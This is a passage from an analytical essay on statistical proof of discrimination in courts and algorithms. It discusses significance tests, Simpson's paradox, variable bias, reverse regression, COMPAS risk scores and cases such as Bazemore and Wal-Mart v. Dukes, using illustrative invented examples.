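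A prediction for one woman is less precise still. Even if the analyst knew the exact average salary of men in her grade, her own salary as a man could plausibly have been almost $20,000 above or below it.

Testing many people separately also creates false alarms. At the 5% significance level, an analyst who tests 1,000 people should expect to wrongly flag about 5% of those the firm treated fairly. If the firm treated all 1,000 fairly, that is about 50 people. If it mistreated 100 of them and the tests detected 30% of those, the analyst would flag about 30 people correctly and about 45 wrongly (5% of the other 900).

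The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the analyst would flag a person only if the gap was more than about four standard errors, instead of about two. That prevents nearly all the false alarms, but the analyst misses most of the people the firm mistreated.

Walk a Mile reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a system treats everyone fairly, an analyst who tests 12 group gaps at the 5% level should expect 0.6 false findings, and one who tests 56 should expect 2.8. Kaye and Stern's guide has a section for judges on how many tests an expert has done. They also suggest asking experts which other approaches they considered and what the results were. An expert who calculated 56 gaps and reported only the largest should be prepared to answer questions about the other 55.

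An analyst who can run the program and flip an attribute doesn't need error estimates. Dodge and colleagues changed only race in about 1,000 records and found 23 in which the model's prediction reversed. Each reversal is a fact about how the program treats that record, so they didn't need a significance test. The need for error estimates therefore favors averages only when the analyst has to infer how people would have been treated.

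Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, have another way of combining many comparisons into one number. The analyst sorts loan applicants into classes, for example by income and credit history, and counts the approved and rejected members of each group within each class. The test statistic is

F = Σ (n − e)² / e

where n is the number of people in one of these cells, such as rejected women with low incomes, and e is the number to expect there if, within each class, decisions are unrelated to group. The sum covers every cell in every class. If the lender's model is fair in this sense and the sample is large, F approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve whose shape here depends on the number of classes. The analyst can use it to fix the chance of wrongly calling a fair model unfair, at 5% for instance, for all the classes together.

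Hurlin and colleagues recommend such tests as a replacement for rules of thumb. The best known is the EEOC's four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Two invented lenders show the difference:

| Approvals | Women's rate ÷ men's rate | Four-fifths rule | F (5% limit: 3.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 men, 4 of 10 women | 0.67 | Adverse impact | 0.8 |
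| 300 of 500 men, 260 of 500 women | 0.87 | No adverse impact | 6.5 |

The first lender fails the rule because of a difference that chance could easily produce, while the second passes despite a difference that chance would rarely produce.

The test can also detect unfairness that a group gap misses. In the pay-rise example from the previous section, with 100 men and 100 women in each job, both group gaps are zero. But F squares the differences, so they can't cancel out, and its value is 16.7, above the limit of 5.99 for two classes.

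A jury would learn little from the figure 16.7, because it isn't in dollars or percentage points, doesn't show which group did worse, and grows with the number of people even if the rates stay the same. Hurlin and colleagues' test provides the single number and the control over error that Matloff wants, but not the plain statement.

Hurlin and colleagues tried their tests on a database of retail borrowers. The tests rejected fairness for models that used gender as an input. Most models without gender passed, but some highly non-linear ones failed. Hurlin and colleagues call the models that passed fair, which overstates the result, because a pass shows only that the data don't rule fairness out. Matloff accepts Hurlin and colleagues' suggestion that they were the first to bring significance tests to machine-learning fairness, but the later version of their paper mentions a 2012 method by Kamiran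 and Calders that used a significance test.

### Comparing models and groups

Matloff's point about comparisons applies better to companies than to courts. A sex-discrimination suit normally concerns one pair of groups and one employer's past decisions, so there is little to compare. A company choosing among five hiring models, with eight groups to consider, would have 280 gaps to look at.

The company then needs a further summary, and its choice of summary can determine which model it picks. Suppose that one risk-scoring model has a gap of 0.5 points for each of 12 pairs of groups, while another has a gap of 0.2 points for 11 pairs and 1.5 for the twelfth. A company that ranked the models by average gap would choose the second, which averages 0.31 points against the first model's 0.5, even though its largest gap is three times as large.

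A few numbers can sometimes summarize a large table. In Matloff's COMPAS table, the difference between the Black and White models' scores is 0.50 points for Black defendants' records, 0.52 for White defendants', 0.59 for Hispanic defendants' and 0.60 for the rest. An expert could tell a court that being scored as Black rather than White adds between 0.5 and 0.6 points, and omitting the four separate figures would lose little information. However, the expert would have to calculate all four to know that this summary is adequate.

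### Empathy

Matloff writes that empathy in judges and jurors is crucial, especially when a juror and a defendant are of different races. He worries that men may feel detached when they hear evidence of discrimination against women. He proposes addressing them directly ("Hey, you men out there!") and telling them what they would earn on average if they were women.

An average may not be the best way to gain a jury's sympathy. Psychologists use the term "identifiable victim effect" for cases where people respond more strongly to one particular person than to a statistic about many. If jurors react this way, a woman describing her own pay would move them more than a mean difference of $9,724. Lawyers seem to want both kinds of evidence. In 94% of the cases that Hersch and Bullock examined, someone presented anecdotes alongside the statistics, partly because courts do not consider statistics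 alone enough.

The sentence about Nolan in Dodge and colleagues' experiment is a counterfactual about one named person. It lowered fairness ratings only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race in such predictions; about a third thought it fair or were neutral. This pattern appeared only after the researchers included views on using race in their analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a counterfactual statement strengthens a juror's existing objection to discrimination but doesn't create one. The workers' race and sex made no significant difference to their ratings. This does not support Matloff's worry about jurors from other groups, although nearly four fifths of the workers were White.

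The appeal to empathy can also distort a damages award. In Matloff's census data, if a jury remembered the men's gap of $9,724 and awarded that amount to each woman, instead of the women's own gap of $8,243, it would overcompensate the women by 18%.

Experts have their own reason to be cautious, because a statistician who opens with "Hey, you men out there!" may sound more like the claimant's lawyer than an objective expert. Rule 702 allows expert testimony because it helps the court understand the evidence or decide a fact, and Kaye and Stern say experts should be as objective in litigation as in their other professional work.

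### How courts have received regressions

Courts have long experience with something close to what Matloff recommends, the regression coefficient for sex or race. Hersch and Bullock studied 78 federal Title VII decisions from 2000 to 2013 that involved such regressions. Plaintiffs presented a regression in 74 of them. They won 22 of the 40 cases in which only they presented one, and 8 of the 34 in which the employer did too.

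The researchers noted whether each opinion mentioned any of three standard criticisms, namely that the regression left out relevant variables, used an unsuitable or small sample, or lacked statistical significance. At least one appeared in 66 of the 74 cases. Plaintiffs were 28.8 percentage points less likely to win when a criticism appeared, controlling for the type of case and whether the employer had its own regression. When only the plaintiffs had a regression, the difference was 36.0 points.

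Hersch and Bullock's data don't establish the conclusion in their abstract that merely raising these criticisms, even spurious ones, reduces plaintiffs' chances. They counted every criticism whether or not it was valid, and often couldn't tell from the opinion whether it was. Weak regressions attract more criticism and also deserve to lose more often, and a judge who rejects a regression usually has to say what is wrong with it. Only eight cases had no criticism, and plaintiffs won six of them, or 75%, compared with 36% of the cases with criticism. If two of those six had gone the other way, the 75% would have been 50%. Many of the decisions were also rulings on motions rather than verdicts.

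The individual cases are more persuasive. In Sears, the EEOC's regression allowed for age, education, the job applied for and three kinds of experience. Sears objected that the regression left out qualities such as assertiveness and physical appearance, and the trial court accepted the objection without requiring proof that men and women differed in these qualities. The court also said that omitting important variables would inflate the estimated effect of sex on pay, but an omitted variable distorts the estimate only if it is related to both sex and pay, and it can shrink the estimate as well as inflate it.

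In Cason v. Nissan Motor Acceptance Corp., the defence added 67 variables for the month in which each loan was made. The variables were not statistically significant as a group, but adding them raised the p-value from 0.073 to 0.107.

Walk a Mile is open to the same tactics, since its result also depends on the choice of covariates and its standard error grows when an analyst adds useless ones. Hersch and Bullock propose that courts appoint independent economists, paid by both sides, to review the statistical evidence before it reaches the judge or jury. This would make a case more expensive, but it would help with a detailed analysis as much as with a single number.

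## What a single number can hide or distort

In Sears and Cason, the lawyers disputed which covariates belonged in a regression. An analyst must also decide whose records to combine and which outcome to study. Any of these choices can change the size of the gap between groups, and sometimes its direction.

### Combining the records of different departments

Kaye and Stern invent a university with two colleges. It admits 44% of men and 33% of women, so the women's rate is about three quarters of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule. The figures for each college look very different:

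| College | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Business | 50 of 200 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Both | 350 of 800 (44%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |

Neither college favours men. Most women applied to the business college, which rejects three quarters of its applicants, while most men applied to the engineering college, which rejects half.

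With a small change to the table, the gap within each college reverses instead of vanishing. If engineering admitted 110 of the 200 women and business admitted 120 of the 400, women would do better than men in both colleges, with 55% against 50% in engineering and 30% against 25% in business. But the university as a whole would still admit a smaller share of women (38%) than men (44%). Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Kaye and Stern also use the name for their milder version.

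Walk a Mile gets this right if college is one of the covariates. In the original table, treating the women as men gives 50% of 200 plus 25% of 400, or 200 admissions, which is the actual number, so the group gap is zero. If the analyst leaves college out, the gap is the full ten points.

An analyst who wants one figure for the whole university can also compare men and women within each college and then combine the comparisons. The usual method, named after Mantel and Haenszel, uses odds, the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection. A simple ratio of rates can make the same facts look alarming or trivial, depending on whether it compares selection or rejection. In another of Kaye and Stern's examples, an institution selects 5% of men and 1% of women, so women have one fifth of the men's chance of selection but only 1.04 times their risk of rejection. The ratio of the odds avoids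 this problem because switching from selection to rejection only inverts it.

The common odds ratio is

OR = Σ(a_k × d_k / n_k) / Σ(b_k × c_k / n_k)

where, in college k, a and b are the numbers of women admitted and rejected, c and d are the numbers of men admitted and rejected, and n is the total. For the altered table this gives

(110 × 300/800 + 120 × 150/600) / (90 × 300/800 + 280 × 50/600) ≈ 1.25

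so women's odds of admission are about 25% higher than those of men who applied to the same college. Ignoring college gives an odds ratio of 0.80.

A common odds ratio makes sense only if the colleges' separate odds ratios are similar. Here they are 1.22 and 1.29. To test whether they differ, the analyst can take the difference between their logarithms, divide it by its standard error and square the result. A value above 3.84 would be evidence of a difference at the 5% level, and the value here is 0.04. In the earlier pay-rise example, with 100 men and 100 women in each job, the common odds ratio is exactly 1, but the test value is 16.4, so the analyst should report the two jobs separately.

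The test is weak when samples are small. With ten men and ten women in each job and the same approval rates, it gives only 1.6, and an analyst who relied on it would combine two jobs with opposite gender disparities. Lawyers therefore have plenty of room to argue about what to combine, as they did over Wal-Mart's stores in Wal-Mart v. Dukes.

### Covariates that discrimination has shaped

Adjusting for college was reasonable because the applicants chose their college. Adjusting for something that the employer decided is riskier. Consider two invented firms, each with 100 men and 100 women:

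- Firm A pays junior men $50,000 and senior men $70,000, and women $1,000 less in each grade. It has promoted 60 of the men but only 30 of the women, who are equally qualified.
- Firm B pays everyone $2,000 for each year of experience on top of a basic salary, and then pays women $1,000 less. The men have 12 years of experience on average and the women have nine.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
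| Difference in average pay | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Difference after adjusting for grade (A) or experience (B) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Difference due to the firm's discrimination | $7,000 | $1,000 |

At Firm A, adjusting for grade hides the $6,000 that women lose on average because the firm doesn't promote them. At Firm B, leaving out experience inflates the gap sevenfold. Both firms have the same pair of pay figures, so an analyst can't tell from those figures which firm is which. That requires evidence on how the firm promotes people and whether experience improves job performance.

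Firm B's mistake is omitted-variable bias. The law professor Ian Ayres calls Firm A's mistake included-variable bias, and *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) repeats his example from Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared only people with the same schooling, which would have shrunk the racial difference and hidden the effect of the rule the employees were challenging.

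A covariate can reflect discrimination by someone other than the defendant. Williams (2015) points out in the lecture notes *Discrimination* that people may invest less in education if they expect employers to discriminate against them. She also describes a 1996 study by Neal and Johnson of American workers in their late twenties. Adjusting for a skills test the workers had taken by the age of 18 removed about three quarters of the wage gap between Black and White men, and nearly all of the gap between Black and White women. An employer who pays for those skills has a good case for adjusting for them, but a government that wants to know how much discrimination harms Black workers over a lifetime does not, because unequal schooling may be part of that harm.

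Criminal records raise the same problem. Matloff estimates that Black defendants' COMPAS scores would be 0.50 points lower if they were White, holding prior convictions fixed. But according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), Black and White people who commit the same offence are often arrested and convicted at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. Some of the 1.11 points that Matloff's adjustment removes may therefore come from policing.

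### What Bazemore held about missing variables

An employer can nearly always name a variable that the claimants' regression lacks. The U.S. Supreme Court considered how much such an omission matters in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986). North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service, which advised farmers and households, ran racially separate branches until 1965 and paid its Black employees less. The federal government's expert used regressions to compare employees with the same job title, education and length of service, and found that Black employees earned $331 a year less than White ones in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. Both differences were statistically significant. The appeals court refused to accept the regressions as evidence of discrimination because they didn't include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level".

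All nine justices rejected that standard. They held that leaving out variables normally affects how much a regression proves, not whether a court can admit it. Claimants have to show that discrimination is more likely than not, rather than prove it with scientific certainty, and a regression that covers the major factors may help them do so. The Court added in a footnote that some regressions may be so incomplete that they are inadmissible as irrelevant.

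The Court also looked at what the missing variables could plausibly have done. The appeals court had worried about differences in pay between counties. But the government had evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed least to salaries, and without such a concentration it is hard to see how county differences could explain a racial gap. The lower courts also wanted a measure of job performance. When the service's own expert added one, the gap grew from $384 to $475. (A fifth of the data was missing from that analysis, and the expert couldn't explain the increase.)

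In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), the Second Circuit extended *Bazemore* by requiring a defendant who complains of missing factors to show that including them would weaken the evidence of a pay gap. This rule is sensible because the employer usually has the records needed to check.

Bazemore is less helpful on covariates that an analyst should have left out. The employees also alleged discrimination in the appointment of county chairmen. If they were right, job title was a tainted covariate, and the $331 excluded whatever Black agents lost by not becoming chairmen. The decision also predates Daubert and the current Rule 702, so it may not keep a regression with carelessly chosen covariates from being excluded.

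### Adjusting for risk alone

Jung and colleagues try to avoid both kinds of bias by replacing the usual list of covariates with a single one, an estimate of whatever the decision-maker was legitimately trying to predict. They call this risk-adjusted regression and apply it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked some of these people for weapons. The method has three steps:

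1. The analyst uses all the recorded covariates, including race, to estimate the probability that a frisk of each person would turn up a weapon. The estimates come from the people whom officers did frisk.
2. The analyst compares how often officers frisked members of each group, controlling only for this estimated risk.
3. The analyst calculates how much the result could change if officers had noticed something relevant that they didn't record.

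The second step uses the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ_c + g(μ)

where p is the chance of a frisk for someone in group c with estimated risk μ, and g is a curve that describes how officers respond to risk. With θ set to zero for White pedestrians, θ_c gives the logarithm of the odds ratio between group c and White people with the same risk. The odds of a frisk, relative to White pedestrians, depend heavily on the adjustment:

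| Adjusted for | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Nearly all recorded covariates | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The second row is low because it controls for factors such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races than others but which poorly predict who has a weapon. The third row is higher than the first because the White people police stopped were more likely to be armed. Jung and colleagues estimate that 2.7% of them carried weapons, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped.

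In another simulation, officers ignored race but responded to the same poor cues. The regression with all the covariates correctly showed almost no racial difference in how officers treated people with the same recorded details. The risk-adjusted odds ratios were still 1.6 and 1.7, because the cues led officers to frisk more Black and Hispanic people than the risk justified. The regression with all the covariates is therefore closer to a test of disparate treatment, while risk adjustment is a test of disparate impact.

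The third step can't rule out omitted-variable bias, but it can show how strong the bias would have to be to explain the disparities. In the New York data, the disparities remained under a hypothetical omitted factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, a later version of the paper, bounds the disparity using a single assumption about the average difference between true and estimated risk.

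Risk adjustment works well for frisks because they have one clear purpose and officers record whether they found a weapon. It is harder for salaries because the analyst would need a measure of each employee's worth to the firm, and supervisors' ratings may be as biased as their promotion decisions. Even with a good measure of risk, one coefficient can mislead. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but the order was reversed among high-risk people. Which group fared worse overall depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no court ruling that settles how to do that.

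### Direct and reverse regression

Reverse regression, which compares the qualifications of equally paid people, can identify a different group as disadvantaged than Walk a Mile does. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) describes a study of academics at the University of Illinois. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. But women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men on the same salary, which suggests discrimination against men. American census figures for 1959 show the same pattern by race. White men earned more than non-White men with the same schooling, and also had more schooling than non-White men with the same income.

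With one qualification, the two regressions are

pay = b × qualification + a × male

qualification = c × pay + d × male

where "male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the constants are left out. The direct estimate of how much more the employer pays men is a. The reverse estimate is −d/c, which converts the difference in qualifications into dollars.

Suppose an employer pays $1,000 for each year of experience and underpays women by $1,000. Men have two more years of experience on average. Within each sex, experience accounts for half the variation in pay, and the rest comes from factors that the employer knows about but didn't record, which are equally common in both sexes. The direct regression, of pay on experience and sex, correctly estimates that women are underpaid by $1,000. In the reverse regression, of experience on pay and sex, men have half a year more experience than equally paid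 women, and each extra dollar of pay goes with 0.0005 more years of experience. The resulting estimate is −0.5/0.0005, or −$1,000, which wrongly suggests that the employer underpays men.

Two people with the same salary may have different amounts of experience, because unrecorded factors can also affect salary. The best estimate of a person's experience therefore lies between the amount estimated from salary alone and the average for that person's sex. Men have more experience on average, so the estimate is higher for a man than for a woman with the same salary.

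Direct regression can also fail. Suppose instead that pay depends exactly on sex and true qualifications, but half the variation in recorded qualifications within each sex is measurement error. With the other figures unchanged, the reverse regression gives the correct $1,000 and the direct regression gives $2,000. As Williams says, neither method is more correct in general. Which one gives the right figure depends on how the data were generated.

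Among models that include several worker qualifications, Goldberger found only one that justifies reverse regression. It treats each qualification as a separate indicator of the employer's overall assessment of productivity. If that model is right, reversing the regression for schooling, for experience and for length of service should give the same pay gap each time, apart from sampling error. Data from a Chicago bank passed this test. The direct estimate there was that men were overpaid by 16%, and the reverse estimate was 3%. A national sample from 1976 failed the test badly for both sex and race. Goldberger concludes that nobody should take reverse regression seriously without the information needed for the test.

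This is a fair condition, though some advocates of reverse regression would reject it, arguing on ethical grounds that equally paid people should be equally qualified, whatever the statistical model. Goldberger also remarks that the method obviously appeals to employers because it tends to show less discrimination against women and minorities, and that defendants had already used it in court. An expert who testifies about a Walk a Mile gap should be prepared to respond to a reverse regression.

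### Whether COMPAS is biased against women

The choice of outcome can also leave the main question open, even when the estimate is accurate. Women in the COMPAS file averaged a score of 4.05. Matloff estimates that they would have averaged 3.60 as men with the same characteristics, and concludes that COMPAS seems to have a substantial bias against women.

His calculation doesn't use data on who reoffended, which Corbett-Davies and Goel include in their analysis of the same Florida county. Among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the scale.

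Both results suggest that the scores are too high for women, but they imply different remedies. Lowering women's scores by about half a point would eliminate Matloff's gap, but a given score would still mean less risk for a woman than for a man. If the county instead lowered women's scores by two points wherever the scale allows, a 5 would mean about the same risk for both sexes, but the women's mean would fall below 3.60 and the gap would change sign. Under Matloff's interpretation of the gap, the corrected system would be biased against men.

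People have to decide whether defendants with the same record should get the same score, or whether the same score should mean the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour equal risk at each score, because a judge who relies on scores that ignore sex will detain some women while releasing men who are more dangerous. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women. Its Supreme Court approved the practice in State v. Loomis (2016) on the grounds that it makes the scores more accurate, but didn't rule on whether it violates equal protection.

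The objection is that a man then gets a higher score than a woman with the same record because of what other men have done. The same reasoning would justify raising the scores of any racial group with a higher recorded rate of reoffending, including a group that police watch more closely.

Recorded reoffending is an imperfect measure because it counts arrests and convictions rather than crimes. If police were less likely to arrest women than men for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending would be smaller than the recorded difference. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this problem.

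It's also unclear what causes the 0.46-point gap in Matloff's bootstrap analysis. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe COMPAS as gender-neutral. If the program doesn't use sex, two defendants who give identical answers to its long questionnaire must get the same score, and the gap must come from answers missing from Matloff's short list of covariates or from a poor fit. But *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a University of Toronto lecture page, lists sex among the main factors in the score. The standard error of 0.05 doesn't help choose between these explanations.

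### Why individual results have the same problems

An advocate of one summary number can reply that individual gaps depend on the same choices. At Firm A, an analyst who holds grade fixed would report a gap of −$1,000 for every woman, and a list of 100 such figures would not reflect the promotions they missed. At Firm B, an analyst who left out experience would tell every woman she had lost $7,000. Flipping the sex of one COMPAS defendant would show whether sex affects her score, but not whether the score overstates her risk.

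Structural counterfactuals can account for the lost promotions because they let a woman's grade change with her sex. But the analyst needs an equation for how sex affects promotion, and has to decide whether the firm is responsible for that effect.

Detailed results help most when the distortion comes from pooling data. A table by college is enough to reveal Simpson's paradox, and a plot of frisk rates against risk shows where one group's rate overtakes the other's. In Bazemore, the government supplemented its regressions with a list of 29 Black employees in 23 counties who earned less than White colleagues in the same county with comparable or lower positions and comparable or shorter service. The list helped answer the objection about county pay, but like the regressions, it took each employee's position as given.

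## Lawsuits about a whole group

In Bazemore, the government claimed that the Extension Service discriminated as a regular practice. To prove this, a plaintiff has to show how the employer treated the group as a whole. The 29 underpaid employees could support the government's regressions but not replace them, because 29 cases might have come from a few prejudiced supervisors.

### The two stages of proof

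The U.S. Supreme Court explained how such claims work in Teamsters v. United States (1977). The federal government accused a trucking company of keeping Black and Hispanic employees out of long-distance driving, which paid better than the jobs most of them had. Black and Hispanic people made up 9% of the company's 6,472 employees but held only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance driving jobs (0.7%).

At the first stage, the government had to show that discrimination was the company's standard operating procedure, but not that every person it wanted compensation for was a victim. An employer can respond that the figures are wrong or prove little, for instance because it made too few decisions to reveal a practice. The trucking company argued that it had hired few drivers since Title VII took effect in 1965, but it had hired many, nearly all of them White. If the employer's response fails, the court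 can order the employer to change its practices without further evidence.

The second stage deals with compensation for individuals. The Court presumed that the company had discriminated against each member of the group who had applied for a driving job, and required the company to prove a lawful reason for turning that person down. A persuasive group figure therefore helps every member, even though it doesn't show which members were discriminated against.

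The government also called witnesses who described more than 40 incidents. The Court said the witnesses "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life", but it rejected the company's argument that statistics alone can never establish a pattern.

### How large a difference has to be

In Teamsters nobody needed a formula. For less extreme cases, the Court adopted one in Castaneda v. Partida (1977), which concerned the selection of grand jurors in a Texas county. If a group makes up a share p of the eligible people, and x of the n people selected belong to it, the shortfall in standard deviations is

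z = (np − x) / √(np(1 − p))

Mexican Americans were 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned. The expected number was 688 and the standard deviation was 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that social scientists would doubt that a difference of more than "two or three" was random. Chance produces a difference of at least two standard deviations about once in 22 samples, but one of at least three only about once in 370.

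Three months later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the result depended on whom the analyst counted as eligible. The district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, and 15 of them (3.7%) were Black. The government compared this with the Black share of teachers in St. Louis city and county combined. The district wanted to leave out the city, which was trying to keep its teaching staff half Black.

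| Comparison pool | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 |
| County only | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 |

The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose the pool. Someone has to make this choice before applying the formula, just as an analyst has to choose the covariates before running a regression.

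The number of standard deviations also depends on the amount of data. If Hazelwood had hired four times as many teachers at the same rate, the shortfall against the county would have been 3.5 standard deviations instead of 1.7. The four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, has the opposite weakness because it ignores sample size. Under the guidelines, a difference too small to violate the rule may still matter if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not matter if the numbers are small.

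Neither test adjusts for differences in experience or education, except through the choice of pool. A regression or a Walk a Mile gap can adjust for them, but an expert still has to decide whose records to combine.

### Wal-Mart and the right level of aggregation

That decision dominated the best-known American case on group statistics. In 2001 several women sued Wal-Mart, alleging that it paid women less than men and promoted fewer of them. They wanted to represent about 1.5 million current and former employees, so they needed a judge to certify a class, which means allowing a few plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The rules require, among other things, at least one question common to every member's claim.

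Justice Antonin Scalia later wrote that the company had about 3,400 stores in 41 regions and that local managers had wide discretion over hourly pay and the first steps into management. The women argued that a strong corporate culture let bias influence this discretion throughout the company.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Class* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how two experts reached different results from the same payroll data. Richard Drogin, the expert for the women suing Wal-Mart, ran regressions for each of the 41 regions. After controlling for seniority, performance and other factors, he found that women earned between 5% and 15% less than men in each year, and that the gaps were statistically significant in every region. Wal-Mart's expert, Joan Haworth, divided most stores into smaller units, such as the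 grocery division, and ran about 7,500 regressions. She found scattered gaps in hourly pay but no general one.

Wal-Mart objected that Drogin should have used a Chow test before combining the stores. This test compares a single regression for a whole region with separate regressions for its stores:

F = [(R − ΣR_k) / (c(S − 1))] / [ΣR_k / (N − cS)]

R is the sum of squared errors in the single regression, and R_k is the same sum for store k's own regression. S is the number of stores, c is the number of coefficients in each regression, and N is the number of employees. A large F means the separate regressions fit the data better than the single regression does, by more than chance would explain.

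The usual form of the test checks whether any coefficient differs between stores, not just the one for sex. If stores in expensive towns pay everyone more, F can be large even when every store underpays women by the same percentage. Failing the test is therefore a reason to allow for local pay levels, but not necessarily a reason to analyse each store separately. The judge noted evidence that the stores followed common policies and that managers often moved between them. He left the question of the test for trial and certified most of the class.

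In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision, with four of the nine justices dissenting on whether the women's claims shared a common question. The majority had two objections to the statistics. First, a regional pay gap might come from a small number of stores, in which case it would not be evidence of a gap in the others. Second, even a gap in all 3,400 stores would not be enough, because managers who use their own judgement may have different reasons for their decisions, and the women had not identified a specific practice that connected their claims. The majority considered a policy of leaving decisions to local managers the opposite of a common practice.

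The first objection is statistically sound, though better figures could in principle resolve it. The second would remain, because those figures would still not show why each store had a gap.

The women tried again with a class of about 150,000 in three regions that included California. This time their statistics went below the regional level. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Class Certification* (2013) gives the number of districts with statistically significant gaps in promotion:

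| Region | Promotion to management trainee | Promotion to support manager |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 of 19 | 16 of 20 |
| 19 | 6 of 13 | 9 of 14 |
| 18E (Sam's Club) | 2 of 10 | 2 of 18 |

District managers chose the trainees, so the first column matches the level at which Wal-Mart made those decisions. Store managers chose the support managers, and no individual store showed a significant gap. The women's lawyers said that each store had too few promotions to analyze separately, so they analyzed districts instead, but the judge answered that this raised the Supreme Court's objection again. Store managers also set hourly pay, and in each year at least 74% of stores had no significant pay gap.

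The judge, Charles Breyer, called the figures underwhelming because the gaps were not significant in a majority of units across the different decisions. That understates their strength as evidence that something was wrong. If sex had played no part in choosing trainees, about two of the 42 districts should have shown a significant gap by chance, but 19 did. Breyer, however, was asking whether the women had significant proof of a general policy in each region, and he concluded that they didn't. He also said they had "amassed substantial evidence of discrimination", and let the individual plaintiffs continue with their own claims.

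### What small units can show

Before the 2011 decision, a group of Law and Economics Professors (2011) warned the Supreme Court about judging discrimination unit by unit. Their brief imagines law schools that admit students purely on a test score. The central testing office subtracts one point from every woman's score. Each school has 200 applicants, half of them women, and admits 100. The women are as able as the men. An applicant's score varies from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of four points.

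Under these assumptions, roughly 55% of men and 45% of women get in. In one school this gap is about 1.4 standard errors. Only 26% of the schools would show a statistically significant gap, and in about 7% women would outnumber men, even though the discrimination is deliberate and affects every woman. In ten schools combined, the gap is more than four standard errors.

The example shows why a lack of significant results in small units is weak evidence of fairness. It doesn't show that Wal-Mart discriminated everywhere, because the professors assume a single central practice, and whether one existed was in dispute.

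A similar calculation for pay shows how little the 74% figure reveals. Suppose that each store employs 60 men and 120 women, and that after adjustment for covariates, pay varies with a standard deviation of 15%. The standard error of one store's gap is then

15 × √(1/60 + 1/120) ≈ 2.4 percentage points

If every store underpays women by 3%, the true gap is about 1.3 standard errors, and the estimated gap will be statistically significant in about 24% of stores. If one store in five underpays women by 15% and the rest pay them fairly, nearly all the stores that underpay will show a significant gap, and so will 5% of the fair ones by chance, so the total is again about 24% of stores.

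| | Every store underpays women by 3% | One store in five underpays women by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap across stores | 3% | 3% |
| Stores with a significant gap | 24% | 24% |
| Stores where women's adjusted pay is lower | 90% | 60% |

These stores are invented, but they show that neither the regional average nor the number of stores with significant results can distinguish a general practice from a local one. The last row can, and it is the basis of a sign test, which counts the units where women do worse and compares that count with the half expected if sex made no difference. The women's lawyers submitted such a test with their final brief in 2013, arguing that insignificant results still form a pattern if they are consistent.

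Breyer agreed that it was some evidence but not that it was strong enough. The invented stores suggest he was right to be cautious about a significant result alone. By chance, women would earn less in about 125 of 250 stores, with a standard deviation of about eight. The first company would have about 224 such stores and the second about 150, so both would easily pass the usual threshold for significance. They differ in the share of stores where women earn less, which Breyer's ruling doesn't report.

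An expert who expects this dispute would do better to estimate how much the true gap varies between stores. A multilevel model does this by analysing all the stores together and separating real differences from sampling error. The law and economics professors point out that this approach requires data from many stores at once. Dividing the class before the analysis would prevent the expert from finding out whether the stores differ.

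They also defend group figures for calculating compensation. Suppose a company promotes 60 men, 100 women were all better qualified, and each promotion is worth $10,000. Each woman had a 60% chance of promotion without discrimination, so each could prove in a separate trial that she would more likely than not have been promoted. The company would then pay $1,000,000 for a loss of $600,000. If only 40 of the promotions should have gone to the women, each would have had a 40% chance, and they might all lose their cases.

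This is a good argument about the total, but the Court in Dukes disapproved of a plan to try a sample of the claims and apply the results to the rest. It reasoned that Title VII lets an employer defend its decision about each employee who seeks back pay.

### A fair total and an unfair step

An employer can also rely on averages by arguing that its overall results are fair. Connecticut v. Teal (1982) limits this defence. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department to pass a written test, then chose among those who passed.

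| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) |

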